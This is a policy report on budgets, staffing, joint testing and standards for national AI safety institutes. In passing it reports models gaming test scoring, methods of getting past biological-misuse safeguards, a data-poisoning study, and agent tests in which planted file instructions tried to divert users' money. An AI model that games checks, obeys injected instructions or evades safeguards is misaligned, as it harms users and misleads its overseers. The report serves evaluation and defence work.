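The British institute has a much larger budget than the rest. DSIT plans to give it £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, not counting the extra £120 million that ministers announced in October 2026. Australia announced its institute in November 2025 with A$29.9 million and planned to open it in early 2026, according to the blog hey.paris. Singapore's digital trust centre, which became its safety institute, had a set-up grant of S$50 million in 2022.

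| Institute | Public funding | Rough yearly amount | Staff or results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66m in 2025–26, then £60m a year plus the October 2026 money | US$80–89m before the October money | Over 100 technical staff; more than 30 advanced models tested |
| United States | US$10m at the start and still US$10m a year in late 2026 | US$10m | Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 |
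| Canada | C$50m over five years, then another C$50m | US$7m before the second sum | 24 outside projects; guidance on reporting evaluations |
| Singapore | S$50m set-up grant | US$7m if it lasts five years | Attack tests on a leading model by 2024 |
| Australia | A$29.9m | About US$5m if it lasts four years | Hiring for a 2026 opening |

When CFG compared the institutes in 2024, it listed Japan's funding as unclear and left out South Korea because the government had announced too few details. Even the published budgets aren't fully comparable, because an institute inside a larger agency can use the agency's lawyers, offices and computers without paying for them.

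Britain's institute has produced the most of those in the table, and its yearly budget is about 11 times what Canada's institute started with. But budgets don't explain all the differences. The American institute had only US$10 million, yet it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and then worked with the British institute to test new models from both companies before their release. Both companies are American and had good reasons to cooperate with their own government. A country with the same budget but no such companies can't expect the same access.

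The American institute still has its budget, but ministers changed its purpose with a press release. hey.paris says the institute "collapsed", which is too strong, and blames the fact that it existed at the president's discretion. It argues that Australia should give its own institute a basis in law. That would make the institute's purpose harder to change, but a law takes a year or more to pass, so a government in a hurry could open the institute first and legislate afterwards.

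### What an evaluation costs

Institutes rarely publish what a single evaluation costs, so a planner has to estimate the cost of each step. To test whether a model can help someone break into computer networks, a team first writes tasks that resemble real attacks. Outside experts check that the tasks are realistic and attempt some of them, so that the team can compare the model with people. The team then runs the model many times, because it may fail a task on one run and solve it on the next. Finally, someone reads the records to check whether the model solved the task or found a trick that the scoring missed.

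The table uses invented but plausible amounts of work. It prices staff at C$250,000 a year and computing at US$3.92 an hour, the median on-demand price for an H100 chip in November 2026.

| Item | First evaluation in a field | Repeat on a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Three people for six months: C$375,000 | Two people for one month: C$42,000 |
| Outside experts | C$60,000 | C$10,000 |
| Computing | Eight chips for four weeks: C$28,000 | Eight chips for two weeks: C$14,000 |
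| Total | C$463,000 | C$66,000 |

The first evaluation in a field costs seven times as much as a repeat. An institute that tests six models in one field pays about C$790,000, or C$132,000 per model. If it tests each model in a different field, it pays C$2.8 million and can't compare the models. This is the strongest reason for a small team to stay in one field.

Computing is a small part of the cost in this example. It would be a larger part for tests in which a model works alone for many hours, or for a closed model whose company charges by use. But even if the computing for a repeat cost ten times as much, the total would be only C$192,000. A small institute is much more likely to have too few staff than too little computing power.

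Senior specialists cost more than the average of C$250,000 because AI companies want them too. If the institute needs six at C$400,000 each, they will take C$2.4 million of the C$4.6 million. The remainder pays for nine other people, for a total of 15 instead of 18. The smaller team is probably still the better choice, because a badly designed test can lead a minister to believe that a dangerous model is harmless, and three extra junior staff won't make up for the lack of a specialist who would notice the flaw.

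### What each level of funding makes possible

With C$1–2 million a year, a government can employ four to eight people. They can read the safety reports that companies publish with new models, explain them to ministers and point out what the companies didn't test. They can also run other institutes' tests on open-weight models without anyone's permission. Such a team can cover several fields, because advising on a field costs far less than creating a new test for it. It can independently check a company's claims about a closed model only by using the model as an ordinary customer would.

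With C$5–10 million, a team of 15 to 30 people can build its own tests in one or two fields and repeat them on every important new model. It should choose fields that larger institutes are likely to neglect. A Canadian team could test how well safeguards work in French and in Indigenous languages, or whether models can attack the control systems that Canadian power companies use.

Canada's total budget reaches this level, but the in-house share of C$4.6 million a year is just below it. The second C$50 million, which the Government of Canada has promised for tracking new risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations of AI models", could change that. If it also lasts five years and all of it stays in-house, the team would have C$14.6 million a year, enough for 58 people at C$250,000 each. If CIFAR again receives 54%, the team would have C$9.2 million a year, enough for 37 people. There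 is a good case for keeping nearly all of it in-house, because CIFAR still has most of its first C$27 million to award and evaluations are what the country has least of.

A government needs far more money to test the most advanced models in several fields before their release and also fund outside research. A modest program might cost C$40 million a year, a third of what Britain spent in 2025–26. That would cover 60 technical staff at C$300,000 each, 20 support staff at C$200,000 each, C$8 million for computing and model use, and C$10 million for grants. The amount could be lower in a country where the companies are based, as the American agreements show. Elsewhere, a government could spend C$40 million and still not get access to the models, so it should get at least one company's written agreement to provide access before hiring the technical staff.

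### What Britain gives away

The most useful free product for a small institute is Inspect, the software Britain's institute uses to run evaluations. The institute released it in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a rule for scoring the answers, and Inspect runs the test and records every step. It has since grown to include more than 100 ready-made evaluations, and governments, companies and universities now use it, according to hey.paris. If three engineers would need a year to build something similar, Inspect saves a small institute C$750,000, or 16% of the Canadian team's annual funding.

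Because the ready-made tests are public, their questions and answers may end up in the data companies use to train their next models, and a model trained on the answers will score too well. A small institute can use the public tests for practice and for rough comparisons between models. For any result that a minister will act on, it should write new tasks, keep them secret and run them in the same software.

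Britain's published findings are also free. The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on two years of tests. Models' success rate rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025 on cybersecurity tasks, and from below 5% to over 40% on software engineering tasks. An institute with 18 people could not have produced these trends, which depend on testing many models in the same way over several years, but it can brief its ministers on them. The figures are a year old, which matters in such a fast-moving field, and they don't show how models perform in other languages or against another country's systems.

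Some of the British work protects people in other countries even if no one there reads it. The institute tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse and found dozens of weaknesses, including new general methods of getting past the safeguards. When a company fixes such a weakness, it usually fixes it for all its customers. Britain also worked with Anthropic on what was then the largest study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training data to give it a hidden flaw. Repeating this kind of work would be a poor use of a small budget.

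Canada has joined, at low cost, an international programme led by the British institute that funds alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. CIFAR funded four projects under the programme in February 2026. Canada pays C$660,000 for the first year, and the researchers also get computing and help from experts. CIFAR didn't have to design a research agenda or set up a new competition in a highly technical field, but a country that joins another's programme has less say over its topics.

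A small institute can't get everything this way. Britain's agreements with AI companies cover British staff, and Britain keeps some results secret because they would help attackers. Free software also doesn't come with people who can tell a good test from a bad one. A government that relied entirely on British reports would have nobody who could judge whether they apply at home.

### The order of the first two years

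Hiring staff and getting access to models take longest, so the institute should start on them first. In its first three months, it needs to appoint a head with technical standing and choose one field to work on. The head should ask ministers which decisions they expect to face in the next two years, since tests that would not inform any of those decisions can wait. The institute can begin talks with AI companies and apply for security clearances before most of its staff arrive.

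By the sixth month, the first four or five people can run existing tests on an open-weight model and publish a short report. The results may add little to what Britain has already found, but the work shows which skills the team lacks and gives job applicants and companies something to judge the institute by. The team can spend the second half of the year building the institute's first test of its own with outside experts in the field.

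In the second year, the team repeats that test on each important new model and briefs ministers on the changes. It should add a second field only after it has repeated the first test at least twice and someone in government has used the results. At the end of the year, someone from outside the institute should compare the team's results with those that larger institutes published for the same models.

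Britain's example shows that a new safety body can start work quickly. CFG found that within 81 days of its launch, the British body had published its first progress report and hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies and similar laboratories. It had £100 million, the prime minister's personal support and permission to work like a start-up inside government. Few ministries will match that, but a leader's support and permission to work like a start-up cost little.

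Most institutes will hire more slowly, and their budgets should allow for it. Suppose an institute with 18 posts fills one a month:

Year 1: average of 6 staff × C$250,000 = C$1.5m

Year 2: average of 16.5 staff × C$250,000 = C$4.1m

The institute spends C$5.6 million of a possible C$9.2 million in two years, even though nothing has gone wrong. With C$3.6 million unspent, officials are tempted to hire weak candidates or rush out grants before the financial year ends. Letting the institute carry the money forward removes that temptation. If carrying it forward isn't allowed, the institute could spend some of the money on contractors to build the first test while it looks for permanent staff.

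### Where small budgets go wrong

The easiest mistake is to take on too many topics, because every ministry has a worry it would like the institute to study. Australia's job advertisements covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse; hacking; loss of control over AI; manipulation of information; and wider risks to society. At the costs above, a first evaluation in each area would cost about C$2.3 million in total, roughly a third of the Australian institute's annual funding if its budget is spread over four years. The institute would have five results it couldn't afford to keep up to date. It could sensibly employ one adviser for each area and build tests in only one.

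Pay is harder to fix, since most civil services have fixed scales and other departments object to exceptions. Canada responded by putting much of the research outside government, where universities and institutes set their own salaries. Those scientists work on safety, but they don't report to the minister and may not have clearance to see secret information. The ministry's own team also has to hire while the ministry shrinks. *Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's 2026-27 Departmental Plan* (2026) projects that spending cuts will remove about 614 full-time posts by 2028–29, about a tenth of the 5,908 planned for 2026–27. The institute is to continue, but managers who are cutting posts elsewhere may not want to create expensive ones. Fixed-term contracts on a special pay scale, or staff loaned by universities, can avoid these obstacles for the half-dozen people who matter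 most.

A well-staffed institute can still fail if companies won't let it see their models. Eight leading developers promised at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to let Britain test their models before release, but the British institute then had trouble getting access, as Hemmadi reports. It has since signed agreements with the major developers, but it had far more to offer them than a small institute does. When Canada's institute launched, Ottawa had not decided whether to test models before release.

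Melika Carroll of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Hemmadi that start-ups are more likely to take part in tests of what their customers care about, such as privacy, security and bias. She is probably right, but companies already have good commercial reasons to fix faults that customers notice. An institute that follows this advice too closely will get plenty of access but learn little about severe risks. Open-weight models are a better place to start. The best are only months behind the leading closed models, and users can remove their safeguards, so the tests show what a malicious user could do.

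Research may offer a longer-term answer. Nicolas Papernot, one of the directors of CIFAR's programme, told the 2025 webinar that cryptography could make developers responsible for the cost of testing. Without handing over its model, a developer might prove mathematically that the model had passed a certain test. If that becomes practical for large models, small countries would gain the most, because they have the least power to demand access.

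Grants that are too small do less visible damage. A one-year grant of C$100,000 can pay for two junior researchers at C$50,000 each or rent about two H100 chips, but not both. It also ends just as a new researcher has learned the subject. Small grants are still useful in a new field because they let a funder try many people cheaply before choosing whom to back. CIFAR's later alignment grants were larger, at C$165,000 with a possible second year. Britain's institute offered up to £200,000 (about C$360,000) per project in a £5 million competition, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

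CIFAR could follow its first 24 projects with fewer, longer grants to the teams that did best. C$6 million would pay for ten grants of C$600,000, each enough for two researchers and a reasonable amount of computing for two years. The teams would have to start by March 2027 to finish before the agreement ends, and CIFAR would have to choose them based on only about a year of results.

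## Balancing research, standards and international work

The specialists who can design a good model test are also the people standards committees and foreign institutes most want to meet. An institute with a dozen of them has to decide how to divide their time among research and testing, standards, and work with other countries.

### What each job involves

Repeating an existing test on a new model takes two people about a month. In the first week they set up access and try a few tasks. They run the full test over the next two weeks and read the records as they come in. In the last week they repeat doubtful runs and brief ministers. Between new models, the team builds new tests, which take about six months each.

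A standards editor might spend two days a week answering comments from other countries, a day with the national committee that decides how to vote, and the rest redrafting. International staff translate test questions, mark answers in their own language, compare results with partners and negotiate what each side may publish.

| Job | What it needs most | First useful result | How the effort goes to waste |
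|---|---|---|---|
| Research and testing | Specialists and access to models | One to six months | No minister or company acts on the findings |
| Standards | Patient editors and evidence from tests | Under a year for national guidance, three years or more for a formal standard | The text is out of date when it appears |
| International work | Senior staff who may share results | About two months for a small joint test | Meetings crowd out the testing |

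### From a test result to a published standard

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on the same school maths problems. The American team measured 96.4% correct answers and the Singaporean team 89.9%, which meant Singapore's measured error rate was almost three times as high. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the teams shared their code and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long an answer it allowed. With corrected settings, Singapore got 96.2%.

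Scores on a reading test ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%, probably because the American team put more work into its instructions to the model. Differences like these matter once a test has legal force. With a pass mark of 92% in maths, Britain and the United States would have approved the model, but Singapore would have rejected it.

Guidance on avoiding such differences took 20 months to appear:

| Date | Step |
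|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | Three institutes discover that small differences in settings change their results |
| July 2025 | A larger joint test measures the effect of several settings on AI agents |
| December 2025 | Institutes meet in San Diego and look for common principles |
| Early 2026 | The US centre publishes draft practices for automated tests and asks for comments |
| July 2026 | The international network completes its first guidance for outside evaluators |

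The US centre hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026) says the consensus there reflected much of the centre's work. The network's guidance builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It directly covers the problems from 2024, with advice on settings, scoring rules, record-keeping and common bugs.

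This guidance is voluntary and has not gone through a formal vote. ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, have a joint committee on AI in which each country has one vote. A national body proposes a project, experts write a working draft, and the committee comments on it. Countries then have 12 weeks to vote on a fuller draft. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process commonly takes about three years. If a country proposed the network's guidance in January 2027, the standard might appear in early 2030, more than five years after the maths test.

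European standards can matter more because companies can use them to show that they comply with the AI Act. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce a set of AI standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

Suppose leading an ISO/IEC standard takes two people three years, one to edit it and one to gather evidence and handle the national committee. At C$250,000 per person per year, that costs C$1.5 million, as much as building three new evaluations. A guidance document in the American style might take three people nine months and cost about C$560,000, because the agency can decide for itself how to respond to comments.

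An institute can reduce the risk of out-of-date standards by limiting them to rules that are likely to last. Rules such as stating a test's purpose in advance and reporting every setting will probably still make sense in 2030. A recommended limit on how long a model may work on a task could be wrong within a year, so it belongs in guidance that the institute can revise quickly.

### The international network's joint tests

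The network of ten institutes has published two joint tests since the 2024 pilot. In the February 2025 language test, Singapore gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to about 700 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts included requests for private information or help with crimes, and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. Members translated over 6,000 prompts and marked the answers in their own languages.

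*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but within about 10–15%. In some languages, including Cantonese and Swahili, a model would warn that a request was harmful and then give part of the harmful instructions. Most results came from a single run and a few human markers, so small differences between languages mean little.

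The July 2025 test covered AI agents, which plan tasks and carry them out using tools such as email. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, which covered nine languages. In some tasks, the agent opened a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* puts the pass rate in English at about 40%. Even in the easiest categories, the agents passed only 60–70% of tasks, compared with about 99% in the earlier test of chat models.

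The danger is probably lower than these pass rates suggest. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also counted an agent as failing if it refused a harmless task and, in some cases, if it couldn't work its tools. With only about 158 tasks per language, a 40% pass rate for one model has a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points either way.

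The results on automated marking are more useful for a small institute. Two AI models marked the agents' work and disagreed with human markers on about 23% and 28% of tasks. In most languages the AI markers were more lenient than the humans. An institute that relied on them alone to save money would therefore sometimes tell ministers that an unsafe agent was safe.

Britain led the hacking tests and ran them with Australia and the EU's AI Office on two open models. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could read and produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), led to almost no extra successes. The agents hit faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the testers may have underestimated the agents.

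### Who ran the tests

An institute can take part in a joint test without learning how to run one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the published record of all ten members in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Canada and Kenya have no record of running a model in any of them. Both translated, marked and analysed answers, and Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, which Singapore ran and scored.

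The records don't show whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles. Canada may have wanted to use its language experts. But its institute needs people who can repeat the test when the next model comes out, and marking another country's results gives them little practice. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test. That would make joint tests slower and more expensive, but more countries could repeat them.

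The scoring tools also worked worst in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. No Indian institute belongs to the network, and Kenya didn't control the tools. Adan and colleagues don't claim that this caused the errors. Still, someone who speaks the language is more likely to notice a bad score, which is a practical reason to give those members more control.

By November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no joint test after July 2025. The United States, which co-led the pilot, did not take part in the test of AI agents. The network has since concentrated on meetings and guidance. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement from early 2026, including that evaluators should report uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. Members still disagreed about how flexible report templates should be. At their July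 2026 meeting in Seoul, they planned more guidance, particularly on agents.

The network is therefore still active, but it is not a joint early-warning system. All three exercises were mainly about testing methods, and none was meant to assess whether a company should release a new model.

### Sharing the cost of tests and research

The test of AI agents had 70 named contributors from nine members. If each worked on it for a month, at a staff cost of C$250,000 a year, the test cost about C$1.5 million, or C$162,000 per member. Each member got results in nine languages, which no small institute could have produced alone. A country that only wanted to know how a model behaves in French could have repeated an existing test for about C$66,000 (C$42,000 for staff, C$14,000 for computing and C$10,000 for outside experts). Joint tests save money on questions that several countries want answered,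 but they cost more than working alone on other questions.

Common standards increase the saving. If two institutes use the same settings and scoring rules, each can rely on the other's results instead of repeating the test. In the 2024 pilot, the teams had to spend time finding out why their numbers differed before they could use them.

Countries can pool research grants as well. CIFAR has committed C$1 million, about 2% of the total, to the Alignment Project, the British-led research fund of more than £27 million. CIFAR's four grants use C$660,000 in their first year, and the remaining C$340,000 could fund two of them for a second year.

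If designing its own competition had taken CIFAR two people for six months and C$50,000 for reviewers, the total would have been C$300,000, almost a third of the money it had to give away. Joining an existing fund avoids most of this cost and shows Canadian officials which ideas other funders find promising. It does little to solve the free-rider problem, because the fund would almost certainly have gone ahead without Canada.

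Before joining a fund like this, a contributor should ask whether its contribution would support projects that would otherwise go unfunded, since the fund might have paid for the best ones anyway. It should also ask who chooses the projects, because AI companies are among this fund's backers and have an interest in the results.

Governments can also coordinate grants without a common fund. When the network launched in November 2024, it announced more than US$11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to NIST's *FACT SHEET*. If each country pays its own researchers, it keeps its own rules and avoids long negotiations. But two countries may then pay for the same study, so they should at least compare project lists first.

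### Where the jobs get in each other's way

International work takes time from the people an institute can least spare. The network held or planned five meetings in the 20 months to July 2026, in San Francisco, Vancouver, San Diego, India and Seoul. If an institute's head spent a week at each and a week preparing for it, the meetings would take 10 of about 87 weeks. Half a day a week for calls would bring the total to about a fifth of the head's time. A large institute can appoint a deputy for this work, but in an institute of 15 people, the head may also be the best judge of whether a test is sound.

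Standards work is slower than research. A researcher who finds a flaw in a test wants to fix it that week, but a standards committee has to persuade countries with different interests. Broad agreement also tends to produce mild wording. One of the network's eight points begins, "Evaluations should be done for a reason," which members are unlikely to oppose. The accompanying advice to state the reason in advance is more useful, because it stops evaluators from choosing a purpose that suits their results.

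Secrecy limits standards and cooperation. In its July 2026 blog post, the Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible, but said evaluators should withhold dangerous material such as test questions about biological weapons and new ways to get past safeguards.

The joint testing mostly avoided this problem by using public tests. Pairs of countries have done more sensitive work. In late 2024 the American and British institutes ran separate but complementary tests of OpenAI's model o1 and, according to NIST, gave the company their findings before the model's public release. Two governments that already share intelligence can do this more easily than ten. A small country might get further by building a close relationship with one partner than by attending every network meeting.

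### How four governments divide the work

Britain put research first. Oliver Ilott, then the institute's director, said in 2024 that the "core problem for governments is one of ignorance", according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, a survey of the early institutes. CFG correctly predicted the same year that Britain would remain the leading member of the network, which it coordinated in 2026. Britain's large testing programme also gives it evidence to bring to standards discussions. Digital Watch's complaint that the institute's focus was too narrow remains valid, since ministers later ruled out work on bias altogether.

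The American institute belongs to a standards agency, and its current name puts standards ahead of safety. CFG thought weak funding might reduce its influence. The institute's budget has stayed at US$10 million, but it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Calling it standards-led therefore understates how much testing it does. The network's use of the institute's document also shows that a small budget needn't prevent influence over standards.

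Politics has been a bigger problem than money. Digital Watch warned in 2024 that Donald Trump might change or dismantle the institute. He kept it but changed its purpose. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). According to ABC News, by November the centre had no permanent head, it had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House. Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026) gives a similar account. It's hard to lead on standards without publishing, because other countries can't check the evidence behind a proposal.

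The EU's AI Office is mainly a regulator, but it can evidently do technical work too. It was one of only three members to run the hacking tests in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). CFG was therefore too pessimistic when it doubted that the office could do a safety institute's work and suggested leaving risk assessment to a new body. Still, one set of tests doesn't prove that the office can keep up with every new model.

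Canada's Standards Council has a separate AI programme that covers testing, certification and participation in global standards, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*. The safety institute therefore doesn't need a large standards team of its own, but its testers' useful findings might never reach the standards committee. One person working in both organisations could prevent that for C$250,000 a year.

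CFG expected governments to confirm shared limits on dangerous AI abilities at the Paris summit in February 2025, but a year later the network's eight points of agreement still contained no such limits. Members found it much easier to agree on how to measure a model than on what result should stop its release.

### Access to models and independence

Adan and colleagues set three conditions for independent evaluation. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods and publish their findings, be able to run and repeat the tests, and have lasting funding. An institute can meet one condition and fail another. For example, if a company provides the model and computing free of charge, the institute may publish freely once and then lose access to the next model.

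An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to soften a criticism or leave out a test, even if the company never makes a threat. Japan's institute has a related problem because, according to Digital Watch, many of its members, including some of its leaders, work there part-time while keeping jobs in industry. That gives the institute current expertise, but those members should not judge their own employers' models.

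A small institute can usually pay for its own use of released models. In the earlier example, computing for a repeat test cost C$14,000. Even at ten times that price, six tests would cost C$840,000 a year, which is a lot for a team with C$4.6 million but manageable for one with C$10 million. It makes sense to save donated credits for extra experiments, so the institute's most important tests never depend on them.

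Access to an unreleased model requires the company's agreement or a law, so funding alone can't secure it. In 2026 the US centre made voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the new administration's priorities. In an executive order signed in June, President Trump asked companies for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

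A month is just long enough to repeat an existing test, but not to build a new one for an unexpected ability or check that the company has fixed a problem. Ninety days would allow at least one round of repairs and retesting. The order also provides for classified tests of AI models, according to the summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. These tests may be better protected from leaks, but allies and outside researchers will find them harder to check.

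The EU has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat matters only because companies want to sell in such a large market. If a small country had the same law, companies might delay their products there instead of handing over a model.

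The advantage of voluntary agreements is that a company may tell a partner more than it would tell a regulator. Some companies told CFG that they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work, so good testers can gain access that the law doesn't guarantee. But the company can end the agreement, so it should specify a minimum testing period, let the institute choose its tests, and allow the company to block publication only of security details.

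The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a useful reminder for the head of any institute. Access to a model is worth little without enough time, a sound test and someone who can interpret the result.

### What the White House accord changes

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no deadlines until the White House published a list of them in December.

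Each company has pledged to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

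None of these commitments gives the US centre a task. Private auditors may now do some checks that a government institute would otherwise do, such as confirming that a company follows its own safety procedures. That could free the centre to concentrate on testing what the models can do, which requires different skills and sometimes secret information.

The weakness is that each company chooses and presumably pays its auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and might gain business from stricter rules, but the question is still a good one, because an auditor who depends on six large customers has a reason not to upset any of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. It overstates the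 problem in saying that safety claims rest "entirely" on tests by companies or their chosen suppliers, because the British and American institutes have run their own tests.

The US centre could do part of this job by setting minimum qualifications for auditors and publishing the tests they should use. It already has experience of testing and guidance. But according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, the head of the task force may instead let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. In that case, the centre would have to persuade that body to use its methods.

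The accord could also make hiring harder. Six rich companies are forming safety teams and engaging auditors by the same date, and many of the people they want could work for a public institute. Other governments shouldn't count on the audits to replace their own tests, since the published commitments don't require the companies to share the results with them.

### Three ways to use 40 staff

Suppose a government can employ 40 people at an average cost of C$250,000 each per year, or C$10 million in total. Five of them handle management and support. The table divides the other 35 in three ways.

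| | Research-led | Standards-led | Partnership-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and testing staff | 28 | 16 | 20 |
| Standards staff | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| International staff | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Fields tested | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Formal standards led at any time | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Other standards commented on | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Joint tests a year | Joins one | Joins one | Leads one, joins two |

The outputs rest on simple assumptions. A team of four can test 12 new models a year in one field, build one new test and brief ministers. Leading a formal standard takes two people, and commenting on one takes a quarter of a person's time. Two people handle meetings and agreements with other countries. Joining a joint test takes one more person, and leading one takes five. The partnership-led institute also lends two people to foreign institutes.

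A research-led institute can warn ministers about the widest range of dangers and offer its evidence to partners, but it has little influence over the rules companies follow. This division of the budget suits a country where companies build the most advanced models, because the institute has a good chance of seeing those models before release.

The **standards-led** institute can shape rules that last for years, and its country has one vote at ISO/IEC, the same as the United States. But it tests in three fewer fields than the research-led institute, and its first formal standards may not appear until the fourth year. This model makes most sense where a law or government contracts will refer to the standards, since otherwise companies can ignore them.

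The **partnership-led** institute tests fewer fields than the research-led one but gets results from other countries, and its two staff on loan learn methods that partners don't publish. The institute depends heavily on those partners, so if a foreign government changes its priorities, as the American one did, 11 people could lose much of their work.

The partnership-led division is probably the best choice for a country with no company at the frontier of AI. It has a weak claim to early access, and seven teams working mostly on released models would repeat a lot of British work. Five teams can cover the country's own languages and infrastructure, and one of those subjects could be the topic of the joint test that the institute leads. Most of the 11 international staff should be testers who can run models themselves, because a team of diplomats would leave the institute in the position Canada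 and Kenya had in the joint tests.

The government should get written commitments from at least two partners before it hires all 11, because the network has published no joint test since July 2025. If the partners won't commit, the government can move eight of the posts to testing, which adds two fields and turns the institute into the research-led version at no extra cost.

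## Drawing up and revising a five-year budget

A partnership-led institute with 40 staff costs about US$7 million a year, far less than the price of a supercomputer, but one budget has to cover both. This section uses the example of an invented country with about 1% of world income, good universities and no company at the frontier of AI. Its government has US$500 million to spend on AI over five years.

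### The order of decisions

The budget starts with money the government has already promised. In this example, the government owes a university US$20 million for a power connection and site works, and it has signed US$20 million in grants to start-ups.

Officials then estimate the cost of the smallest useful version of each budget line, using the prices from the earlier examples: US$50,000 for an installed chip, US$2.74 an hour for a rented one, and US$180,000 (C$250,000) a year for each member of the institute's staff.

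| Line | Smallest useful version | US$m |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1,000 chips (50), 500 rented chips for the two years before they arrive (24), staff and power (19) | 93 |
| Firms | 100 first grants of US$150,000 (15), 150 published trials of AI in ordinary firms at US$100,000 (15) | 30 |
| Safety | An institute of 20 people (20), about 23 university grants (10) | 30 |
| Measurement | Data collection, outside evaluations and audit | 10 |
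| Total | | 163 |

That leaves US$297 million. The reserve comes last, but officials should set its size before they divide the rest, because no department gives money back once ministers have announced it. In this budget the reserve is US$60 million. Half is for rising costs and would cover a 24% increase in the price of all the chips. The other half is for surprises, such as a model with a dangerous new ability.

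The remaining US$237 million is flexible and should go where each additional dollar does the most good. Compute gets US$97 million, for 1,500 more chips and for vouchers that pay part of small firms' cloud bills. Firms get US$100 million, about half to buy shares alongside private investors and the rest for more first grants and trials. Safety gets US$40 million, which doubles the institute's staff to 40 and more than triples the university grants. This division is a judgement, and another planner could reasonably move US$20 million either way.

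| US$m | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: site and chips | 20 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 145 |
| Compute: rental, staff and power | 15 | 15 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 45 |
| Compute: vouchers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Firms: grants and trials | 18 | 22 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 98 |
| Firms: shares | 0 | 8 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 52 |
| Safety institute | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 35 |
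| Safety grants | 1 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 35 |
| Measurement | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Reserve | 0 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 62 | 120 | 98 | 106 | 114 | 500 |

Compute gets 42% of the total, firms 30% and safety 14%. If governments matched what philanthropists expected to give to AI safety in 2026, this country's share would be US$18.5 million a year. Safety funding passes that level in the fourth year.

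A finance ministry would probably prefer to pay US$100 million every year. That would be US$38 million too much in the first year and US$20 million too little in the second, when the government has to pay for the chips. The government therefore needs permission to move money between years, and British experience suggests that it should get this in writing. According to *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) stopped its projects from bringing spending forward between November 2023 and July 2025. Faster projects couldn't use the money that late ones left unspent, so the fund spent £81 million (18%) less than planned. UKRI promised the late projects their full budgets but didn't add the £81 million to later years, which left less for other projects.

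Ministers should also be careful about what they announce. In December 2025 UKRI dropped four projects it had approved and announced, because its budget for the next four years was too small to pay for everything. In the example, ministers could promise the US$203 million of commitments and minimum sizes, and describe the flexible money as a plan that depends on results.

### Why safety staff start small and chips come in stages

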